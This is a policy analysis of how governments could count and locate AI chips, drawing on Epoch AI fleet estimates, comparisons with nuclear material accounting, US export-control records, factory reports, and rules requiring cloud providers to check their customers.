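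Epoch AI estimates the size of CoreWeave's GPU fleet from its electricity capacity. CoreWeave reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. During 2025 it reported only its capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. From the power each type of chip needs, Epoch AI inferred that CoreWeave had installed about 247,000 more GPUs, and it added others that were probably waiting for a connection. To check this, it calculated that the installed chips should have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. This is good agreement for an outside estimate, but the 90% interval for the fleet still runs from 507,000 to 534,000 GPUs, and the difference of 27,000 could make up a leading cluster.

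The other estimates are looser. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals for chip sales that mostly span a factor of about two. It does not subtract chips that have worn out, and its ownership figures leave out Nvidia's unsold stock, which was part of a total inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Chips also spend time in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished buildings before they are installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes a delay of one quarter, which would mean that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running.

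Bookkeeping mistakes can be just as large. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category in its ownership data. The error added about a million nonexistent H100-equivalents, around 5% of the world total, until Epoch AI corrected it in April 2026.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the 4.5 million chips outside the 15.7 million could also be traced, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound depends on their judgement of how many more chips could be traced, and assumes that the known owners still have everything attributed to them. A company that hid some of its own purchases would not show up in the remainder.

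### How much a small error matters

If a registry covered all 20.2 million H100-equivalents and 99% of its entries were correct, the remaining 1% would be 202,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, as for the thresholds above.

The table shows how small a share of the world's stock each cluster represents. The last column gives the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one missing chip, assuming each H100-equivalent is one registered chip.

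| Missing H100-equivalents | What they could do | Share of 20.2 million | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202,000 | 10^26 operations in two weeks | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 29,000 | 10^26 operations in 100 days | 1 in 700 | about 2,100 |
| 2,900 | 10^25 operations in 100 days | 1 in 7,000 | about 21,000 |
| 758 | 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days | 1 in 27,000 | about 80,000 |
| 16 | 5.5 × 10^22 operations in 100 days | 1 in 1.3 million | about 3.8 million |

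About 2,100 checks a year worldwide is a modest programme for finding a shortfall large enough to support a frontier training run, but honest mistakes at first look the same as diversion. If typing errors, late reports and undocumented repairs make 1% of entries wrong, the checks will find about 21 innocent discrepancies along with three diverted chips, and officials will have to investigate all 24. Errors scattered across thousands of owners don't add up to a cluster, but a diverter can hide among them, so improving the accuracy of entries helps the registry more than adding inspections.

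The same percentage also represents more chips each year. According to Epoch AI's figures, total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and 1% of it would be 525,000.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civil nuclear plants do not lose material that someone could use in a weapon. At regular intervals the plant's operator takes stock, and inspectors calculate:

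Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference is almost never zero, because plutonium sticks to pipes and nobody can measure it perfectly in solution. Inspectors compare the difference with the error expected from their instruments and investigate if it is too large for that error to explain. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore take stock more often where the material is most dangerous, and they supplement the subtraction with seals and cameras to detect anything that leaves between visits.

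Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying an agreement on AI chips does not have to be harder than the verification already achieved in nuclear arms control. Among other preparations, he recommends building an incomplete system early, with gaps that governments can close quickly once they have the political will. A registry limited to new chips would be one such system.

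The subtraction is more reliable for chips than for plutonium. Chips come in whole numbers, so once destroyed chips are included, the two sides should match exactly, and any difference means that someone has made a mistake or broken a rule. Unlike plutonium, chips also have serial numbers, so the records can show which chip is missing and which company last reported having it.

In other respects, chips are harder to account for than plutonium. Inspectors can find plutonium by its radiation, but a chip that is switched off gives off no such signal. Plutonium stays within a small number of closely guarded plants, while companies buy and resell AI chips as ordinary commercial goods. Physics sets the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, and that amount barely changes, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. A stolen chip does become less of a concern over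 time, because it wears out and newer chips outperform it, whereas plutonium remains usable for thousands of years.

### Chips sold before the registry begins

Owners would have to declare the millions of chips already in use when the registry starts, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume, and officials would compare the declarations with the chip designers' sales records. Seven companies hold 78% of the computing power that Epoch AI counts, so a few large filings would cover most of the declared stock, and registering the remaining 22% would take most of the effort.

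Scrapped chips make these older accounts hard to complete. CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, and Epoch AI assumes that about half of them were retired in 2023. This assumption adds little error to an estimate of CoreWeave's current fleet, because the old chips were few and slow. But an auditor looking for hidden chips would want to know whether those roughly 8,500 GPUs were destroyed or sold, and who bought them.

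Nuclear inspectors can sometimes test a declaration against physical evidence. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but IAEA analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. A chip carries no comparable trace of who owned it, so officials would depend on witnesses and old invoices.

Older chips matter less as total computing capacity grows. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip goes into the registry, chips sold earlier would make up 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. Their combined capacity would not shrink unless they broke down, however, and three million old H100-equivalents with unknown owners would still provide a great deal of computing power. At that growth rate, each year of delay would also add more unregistered capacity than all earlier years combined.

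### Knowing the owner without the location

Even a complete list of owners would not show where many chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025. About 250,000 were in one data centre in Abilene, Texas, by September. The rest were at Oracle's other sites or still on their way, and sales records do not show how many were in each place.

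Ownership can be unclear. xAI shares one of its main data centres with outside investors, and other companies pledge their chips as security for loans. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that it assigns owners without strict legal criteria and that it did not try to establish which country the chips were in. That is sensible for tracking an industry, but an inspector needs to know who can grant access to the chips. A registry entry should therefore name the legal owner, the company in possession of the chip and the building it is in, and someone should have to update each of these separately.

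Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. It later used customs records to estimate that about 10% of the computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), about 14% of Epoch AI's total of 20 million. The estimates use different methods and periods, but much of the gap arises because they measure different things: what Chinese companies own, what is in China, and what Chinese companies can use.

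## What export controls make sellers record about each shipment

Export controls supply some of the facts that ownership estimates lack, because a seller has to establish who is buying its chips and where they are going. Suppose an American company sells 125 servers, each holding eight H100s, to a cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia. The 1,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. The seller will compile a similar file for any order of this kind, but how much of it reaches BIS depends on the destination and on who owns the buyer.

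### Product, destination and end use

The seller first classifies the product. H100s belong to category 3A090, and the servers that contain them belong to 4A090 or to one of several codes ending in ".z", which BIS uses for products classified elsewhere on the control list that contain the same chips. The classification shows the kind of chip being shipped, and the invoice shows the quantity. The seller often keeps serial numbers in its own files too, because it needs them for warranties.

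The destination largely determines whether the sale needs a licence. A sale to a German or Japanese company in its home country generally doesn't need one. BIS presumes it will refuse licences for China and the rest of Country Group D:5, except for some less powerful chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports a presumption of approval for two other groups of countries that BIS considers risky, D:1 and D:4, and for the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia is in none of these groups, so until November 2026 a Malaysian-owned company could buy the 1,000 chips without a licence.

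The seller also has to consider what the buyer will do with the chips. It usually gets a signed end-use statement, in which the buyer names the end user and site and describes the intended work. Buyers can easily lie in these statements, so BIS publishes lists of "red flags", or warning signs, that a seller must resolve before shipping. A rule on high-bandwidth memory added eight of them, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on the diversion of AI chips. Its warning signs include a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers, and it advises sellers to look closely at customers founded after the controls began in October 2022.

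The question about power is useful for locating chips. A thousand H100s need more than a megawatt, and a seller can ask to see the buyer's electricity contract. A buyer who plans to send the servers on may not have a building with enough power to run them. But the seller keeps the answer on file, and BIS will see it only if the seller needs a licence or an investigator asks for it.

### Finding the parent company

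The seller has to trace who owns the buyer, sometimes through several holding companies, because the licence rules depend on ownership as well as location. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply AI chips to any company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is, wherever the company takes delivery. If the Malaysian cloud company belongs to a Chinese group, BIS will treat the order much like a sale to China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that the presumption of denial still covers such companies.

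The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 left this requirement in doubt. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a worldwide licensing system and a programme under which approved data centres could receive chips without a separate licence for each order. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gave 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date and 15 January 2026 as the date when the approved data centres had to meet baseline security obligations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. BIS never received any reports about installed chips that the data-centre programme might have produced.

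But the rule had moved the parent-company requirement for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations. Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies could argue about whether the requirement still applied. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that sellers need a licence to sell to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in D:5 countries, and had needed one since 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that the gap may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap.

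The dispute also affects what BIS has on record, because a seller who believed it needed no licence would not have applied for one. BIS would then have no application naming the subsidiary, its Chinese parent and the number of chips. That information would exist only in the seller's files and perhaps in shipping papers. The guidance also allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they had, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note, so any such chips are probably still running.

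In November 2026 BIS added that the 2023 requirement also covers chips delivered to someone else on a Chinese company's behalf, for example when the Chinese company is the real purchaser. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS told companies in violation to disclose it voluntarily. These disclosures could reveal some of the missing sales, but only if sellers are willing to incriminate themselves.

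### Licence applications and shipping papers

If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS online. The application identifies the buyer, the end user and any intermediaries, describes the chips and their intended use, and gives the quantity and value. For the Malaysian order, it would give BIS a count, a site, an owner and a stated user in one document. All four describe what is planned, and the actual shipment may differ. A licence for 1,000 chips sets the most the seller may lawfully ship, but the buyer might take 600 or none. BIS can reduce this uncertainty by attaching conditions to the licence, such as a report after delivery or a ban on moving the chips without permission.

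Under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), exporters need only notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship certain less powerful chips to China or to Chinese-owned companies. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024) reported that BIS would not publish a list of eligible chips because its review also considers end users, end uses and volume. An exporter using NAC therefore gives BIS many of the same facts as a licence applicant. According to BIS, a companion exception for D:1 and D:4 countries requires no notice, so the agency learns much less about those sales.

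When the servers leave the United States, the exporter files an electronic declaration with the customs authorities. It includes the classification, quantity, value, recipient and country of destination, and unlike a licence it describes an actual shipment. According to BIS's *Part 743*, the section of the export regulations on special reports, the agency already uses these declarations for the United States' reports to other governments on conventional arms, and doesn't ask exporters to file the same information twice.

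The declaration covers only goods that leave from the United States, and many AI servers never enter the country. For example, TSMC might make the chips in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese company might build them into servers and ship the servers straight to Malaysia. American law still applies, because a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains subject to it after a manufacturer puts it into a foreign-made server. The National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS kept this rule when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The Taiwanese company must therefore follow the same licensing rules as an American exporter, but Taiwan's customs service, not America's, will have a record of the shipment.

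Sellers must keep their export records for five years and produce them if BIS asks. The fullest account of the Malaysian order, with serial numbers, emails and evidence about the buyer, therefore stays with the seller. An investigator who suspects this buyer can obtain it, but an official who wants to know how many chips are in Malaysia would have to collect files from every company that sells there, including resellers that may have closed.

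### Monthly reports on five countries

On 19 November 2026 BIS published a rule that brings more of this information to the agency automatically. Its main purpose is to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent from data centres abroad, but it also requires a licence for AI chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers diversion especially likely in these five countries. It will decide each application individually, taking into account the country's own export controls and cooperation with BIS. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

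The five-country provision does not require a licence if the company taking final delivery, or the end user, has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but the seller must report the sale to BIS. If Microsoft owned the Malaysian data centre, for example, the seller would report the sale of the 125 servers instead of applying for a licence. American companies own most of the computing power that Epoch AI can trace, so the exemption may well cover a large share of the chips going to these countries.

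The report is due by the first business day of the month after the transaction. The National Law Review lists its contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the classification, down to the paragraph of the control list
- the product name and the seller's stock code
- the TPP and the quantity
- the date of the transaction.

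This reporting requirement is the closest the export rules come to a running total of computing power. BIS can multiply each chip's TPP by the quantity and add up what each American company has bought for each of the five countries. Unlike Epoch AI, it doesn't have to estimate prices or divide up Nvidia's revenue. The requirement also applies to companies that re-export chips from one foreign country to another or transfer them within one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the reports should include Taiwanese-built servers that never pass through American customs.

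BIS learns from the monthly reports how many chips a seller supplied in a sale exempt from licensing, within about a month of the sale. For a licensed sale, such as one to a Malaysian-owned company, BIS knows how many chips it approved but may need another source for the number delivered, unless the licence requires a report. BIS could remove this difference by requiring the same monthly report under every licence for the five countries.

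The reports cover only new transactions, so they leave out chips already in these countries. They also don't track a chip after delivery. The export rules define a transfer within a country as a change of end user or end use, so a company moving servers between two of its own buildings in Malaysia doesn't count. The reports also don't show when chips wear out. After a few years, the running total of each company's purchases could be well above the number of chips it still had.

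Serial numbers are also missing from the list. Suppose a seller reports 1,000 H100s and an inspector later finds 1,000 in the building. The counts match, but the company could have sold the original chips and borrowed others for the day. BIS already requires serial numbers under other rules. Exporters of some high-performance computers to higher-risk countries must report them after shipment, along with the end user's address and the air waybill number. eCFR's *High performance computers* shows that this rule was still in force in July 2026. Exporters must also report the serial numbers of thermal imaging cameras for certain shipments of more than 100. Requiring serial numbers for AI chips would extend an existing type of requirement, and BIS says that its instructions for the new reports may change.

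### Reports from the factories

BIS also gets information from chip factories, which can be deceived about who their customers are. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. In January 2025, BIS set out new checks for chip factories and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, known as the foundry due-diligence rule.

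Under this rule, a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip, even if the customer describes it as something else. The factory can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, if the designer qualifies as "authorized", or if a trusted manufacturer or packaging company vouches for the characteristics of the finished chip. This would make it harder for a front company to order AI chips by calling them phone processors.

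Factories that make restricted chips for authorised designers must report to BIS within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They list the designer's name and address, the product names and the number of chips sold, and attach a form recording their checks on the customer. BIS can compare the number of chips reported with the number the designer later sells.

The count need not include chips made for a designer that is both authorised and on BIS's approved list. Designers apply to BIS to join the list, and the largest American ones are presumably on it. If so, BIS learns from these reports about small and unfamiliar designers but not about the companies whose chips fill most of the world's AI data centres. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to find front companies, but a registry would need Nvidia's figures before anyone else's.

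The November 2026 rule tightened the checks by requiring factories to get a licence to supply certain advanced chips, whatever the destination, if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised and will need BIS's approval. The rule should bring more designers to BIS's attention, though it doesn't require reports on approved ones.

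The table compares the main records for an order like the Malaysian one, together with the factory reports and the inspections that may follow.

| Record | Who holds it | Count | Location | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order file | Seller | Exact, often with serial numbers | Delivery address | Buyer and its parent | What the buyer disclosed |
| End-use statement | Seller, and BIS if it comes with an application | Quantity ordered | Intended site | Buyer | Stated end user |
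| Licence application | BIS | Most that the seller may ship | Intended site | Buyer | Stated end user |
| US export declaration | Customs authorities; BIS can use it | Quantity leaving the United States | Country and recipient's address | Recipient | Rarely |
| Monthly five-country report | BIS | Quantity and TPP | Ultimate destination | Parties and their ultimate parents | Any additional end users |
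| Quarterly factory report | BIS | Chips sold to some designers | No | Designer only | No |
| Inspection | BIS | Chips present that day | Confirmed | Partly | What the site reveals |

The "user" column is the least reliable, because a cloud company can truthfully name itself as the end user and then rent out the chips. The cloud company's own records would show who its customers are, and another part of the November rule requires sellers to find out how the data centre checks its customers.

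### Selling H200s to China

Sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, come with more conditions than most. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that eased the review of these sales, requires the exporter to certify several things about its business that ordinary export papers don't cover.

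One condition of the rule in the Federal Register caps total shipments of the product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. To show compliance, the exporter needs a count of the chips it shipped to domestic customers, which export records otherwise lack. The count is only a total for one product and doesn't show which American companies have the chips or where they are. Still, it is a precedent for making domestic sales figures part of an export licence.

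The exporter must also certify that foundry capacity needed for American customers won't go to chips for China. Before any shipment leaves, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the laboratory must be free of Chinese control and can choose a representative sample from a batch instead of testing every chip. The tests give BIS physical evidence that the chips are no faster than the licence allows. For customers in most other countries, BIS relies on the specification sheet.

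The H200 terms produce good evidence about the type and number of chips at the border, but much less about who uses them a year later. Once the chips are in China, the recipient has to keep them physically secure and check its own customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely. BIS can require the recipient to describe these procedures, but it can't easily tell whether the recipient follows them.

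### A plan for site visits

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule for a system that would have given it more information about chips after delivery. Eastland (2026) reported in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* that companies would have needed American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, and that approval would have depended partly on how much computing power each end user wanted.

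The withdrawn draft rule's requirements would have grown with the size of the order. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* described quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose their business activities and how they used the hardware, and let American officials inspect the site. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reported that, for 200,000 chips or more, the draft included a possible requirement for investment in American data centres or security guarantees.

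Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips* reported that small orders might have escaped a licence if the manufacturer monitored the chips' use and prevented the buyer from linking them into a cluster. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so 1,000 of them linked together could do most of a 10^25-operation training run in 100 days. Monitoring by the manufacturer would also have provided current information about the chips long after the shipping papers were out of date.

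The department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. An official said it had never been more than a draft, and a former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. By August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* was reporting plans for a narrower rule, and the November rule is narrower. According to the law firms, it licenses sales by destination and by the data centre's customers, and has no tiers of requirements that rise with order size to include site visits. BIS could still make access for inspectors a condition of a particular licence, but a buyer in a country where no licence is required wouldn't have to grant it.

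### How much BIS can check

BIS checks some of this paperwork in person. Its officials may visit a buyer before granting a licence to check that the business is genuine, or after delivery to check that the goods are at the recorded location. With a list of serial numbers, an inspector at the Malaysian data centre could ask to see about 30 chips picked at random from the list. If 100 of the 1,000 chips were gone, the inspector would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Without the list, the inspector would have to count all 1,000 and would still not know whether they were the right ones.

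Such visits are slow and generally need the host government's consent. CSIS considers BIS under-resourced and argues that it "lacks the scale, tools, and reach to monitor chips across complex global supply chains". CSIS recommends more investigators, more checks abroad, better software for analysing supply chains, and officers posted to places that smugglers ship goods through. It says closer cooperation with customs authorities is most needed in the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong.

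The November rule adds to BIS's work by requiring it to review applications for five more countries, process the monthly reports, and decide on licences for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. The monthly reports will do little to reveal missing chips unless someone compares them with other records. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

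With too few inspectors, BIS would have to choose between focusing on frontier training and focusing on diversion. One visit to a site with 29,000 H100s covers as much computing power as 29 visits to sites like the Malaysian one, so for frontier training BIS would start with the largest clusters. To stop diversion, it might do better to visit small, recently founded companies, because a large American cloud provider has much more to lose by reselling its chips.

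## What data centres must find out and report about their customers

An inspector can confirm that every chip in a Malaysian data centre is where the records say it is and still not know who is using it. American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most powerful AI chips, but for several years those companies could apparently rent the same chips abroad legally. During that time, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links the rise to data centres that sold computing power to Chinese customers, and probably to some smuggling. Only a data centre's operator knows who rents its chips and how many, so a government has to get this information from the operator, either directly or through the operator's suppliers.

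### The case for checking cloud customers

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, find out who owns a company that opens an account, and report suspicious transactions. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to run similar know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The checks would apply only to customers using more than a certain amount of computing power, which the government would adjust over time so that most customers stayed below it. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers.

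Egan and Heim thought controls on renting could be more precise than controls on sales. Once a chip is abroad, the US government can't easily get it back, whereas a cloud company can limit how much a customer rents and cut off access at any time. A government could therefore let a foreign university rent 50 chips while refusing it 5,000. But customers can move to a provider in a country without such checks, so Egan and Heim wanted the United States to persuade other governments to adopt the scheme too.

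*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that most providers can use information they already have, without reading customers' data or code, to tell how much computation a job used and whether it was probably training a model or running one.

A provider can estimate how much computation a customer used from the bill. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 100 days uses 2.4 million chip-hours. That would be 8.5 × 10^24 operations at peak speed, or about 3.4 × 10^24 at 40% utilisation. It is harder to tell what kind of work the chips were doing. A large training run typically keeps the same group of chips busy for weeks, and those chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world. When a company runs a finished model for the public, requests arrive over the internet, and the load rises and falls with the number of users. A provider can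 measure network traffic and electricity use without opening the customer's files.

These signals can mislead. In some newer training methods, a model writes many answers and learns from their scores, so much of the computation looks like ordinary use. A customer could also generate traffic to disguise a training run. Providers see less when a customer rents whole servers and installs its own software.

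A cloud company also can't tell from chip-hours and traffic who owns the customer. A Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary in Singapore with a local address and bank account. The cloud company then has to trace the chain of ownership, just as a chip seller does, but it may have hundreds of customers, and a small neocloud may have nobody trained to do it.

### Earlier American attempts

The United States first tried to require such checks in January 2021, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who had been launching attacks from rented American servers.

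The department proposed a rule three years later, in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to check customers' identities. As the October 2023 executive order on AI had directed, it would also have required cloud companies to tell the department when a foreign customer's purchase could allow it to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's name and an estimate of the number of operations, and would generally have been due within 15 days. This was close to the reporting that Egan and Heim wanted, but it left out American developers.

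Revoking the 2023 order removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still have finished the part about identity checks, but it appears never to have issued a final rule.

In January 2026, BIS still did not consider cloud services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). That month, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS license remote access to controlled goods and punish violations, as it does for exports. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access to include access on a "reckless, or negligent basis", so a company could fall under the law through carelessness. The power would apply only where use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or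 foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee the day after the House vote, according to BillTrack50. It had not become law by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale reviewed its status, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. If it passed, BIS would still have to write the rules setting out what data centres must do.

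### The rule on renting to Chinese companies

BIS acted without waiting for the bill. Since 19 November 2026, section 744.24 of the EAR has required a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips, or servers containing them, to certain data centres outside the United States. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country ("restricted companies" below). Under the export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that this is the case. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply.

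The threshold of about 758 H100s applies to the capacity that restricted companies can use, not to the data centre's total capacity. A site with 50,000 H100s and no restricted customers is unaffected. The threshold appears to cover all of a site's restricted customers together, so two Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each would exceed it.

Section 744.24 does not exempt foreign data centres owned by American companies, as WilmerHale points out. But it does not cover data centres in the United States, according to National Law Review, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering this control, while the same rental from an American company's site in Malaysia would need a licence. The rule proposed in 2024 would have required an identity check for the Virginia rental.

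BIS anticipated that companies might split a rental between buildings. It counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Morrison Foerster notes that digital links count as well as physical ones, and suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power they provide to restricted customers. It is less clear how BIS would treat a customer that rents from two unconnected providers and links the sites with its own software. The distributed training methods described earlier work over ordinary internet connections, so a customer could do this without either provider's help.

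The control also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation that a licence may be necessary if the data centre's customer isn't a restricted company but is training models for one, taking part in such training, or providing models to one. For example, a Singaporean start-up might rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to build a model for a Chinese bank. The data centre's contract is with the start-up, which may have no Chinese owners, so checking ownership alone wouldn't reveal the bank's involvement. The data centre would have to ask whom the model is for. Taken literally, the words about providing models could also cover a start-up that builds a model for its own purposes and later sells it to a Chinese company.

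The one exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products or content for the users of online shops and social media. The computing power must serve no other purpose, and A&O Shearman note that the definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The supplier must also file information with BIS about the arrangement. But an H100 used to rank videos can later be used to train a language model. A filing made when the chips are shipped can't rule this out, so someone would have to keep checking what the chips are used for.

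### A Malaysian example

Suppose a Malaysian neocloud owns 4,000 H100s (about 63.3 million TPP) and has one restricted customer, the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company. The subsidiary first rents 500 H100s. That is 7.9 million TPP, so the rental doesn't need a licence under section 744.24. The neocloud should still find out who owns the subsidiary, because its chip suppliers will have to ask and because the 500 chips count towards its total.

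The subsidiary then increases its rental to 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP. BIS treats this change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within Malaysia, even though no chip has moved, so the neocloud needs a licence before it provides the extra computing power. This applies even if the neocloud bought the chips second-hand and had no part in importing them. If the company ordered more chips for the same data centre, the supplier would also need a licence, on top of the separate requirement for sales to Malaysia.

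BIS also applies a second test, based on an older control on chips supplied "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. In its view, this control has applied since 2023 whenever such an entity was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. The subsidiary in the example uses only 25%. But if it rented 400 H100s from a smaller neocloud that owned 600, it would have 67% of that neocloud's computing power, and the older control could apply even though 400 H100s are well below 12,000,000 TPP.

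| Rental to the Chinese-owned subsidiary | TPP | Share of the data centre | Licence needed on BIS's reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 4,000 H100s | 7.9 million | 12.5% | No |
| 1,000 of 4,000 H100s | 15.8 million | 25% | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| 400 of 600 H100s | 6.3 million | 67% | Yes, under the older control |

The 12,000,000 threshold limits how much computing power a restricted company can use at once, but not how long it can use it. At 40% utilisation, 500 H100s running for a year perform about 6.2 × 10^24 operations, almost twice as many as 1,000 H100s running for 100 days, but only the second rental needs a licence. A threshold in chip-hours would treat the two more consistently.

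A customer could also rent 500 H100s from each of three unrelated neoclouds. It would then have 1,500, but each neocloud would still be below the threshold. This is the compute structuring that Ansari describes. The rule doesn't appear to require anyone to add up the three contracts.

If the neocloud was already renting out the 1,000 H100s before the rule appeared, it has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS applies this deadline to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies, but it doesn't define the word here. A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect that the term includes anything above 12,000,000 TPP. The applications could give BIS its first broad picture of large existing rentals to Chinese companies, although some data centres may prefer to reduce or end a contract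 rather than describe it to the government.

### What to collect, keep and report

The rule operates mainly through the supplier. To show that it doesn't have "knowledge" of a restricted use, a supplier has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. Those checks must cover whether anyone from Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any customer. BIS included control so that companies couldn't avoid the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary, according to National Law Review. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the supplier must keep records of what it learns and be able to show them to BIS.

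When a supplier ships chips without a licence, it must also warn the recipient that renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted companies later would require a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the notice must make clear that the company that uses or transfers the chips for that purpose has to apply. The notice goes to the data centre, not to BIS, but it would make it harder for the data centre to claim later that it didn't know the rule.

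| Information | Who collects it | Who keeps it | When BIS gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns or controls each cloud customer | Data centre | Data centre, and the supplier if the data centre shares it | On request, or with a licence application |
| How the data centre checks its customers | Supplier | Supplier | On request, or with a licence application |
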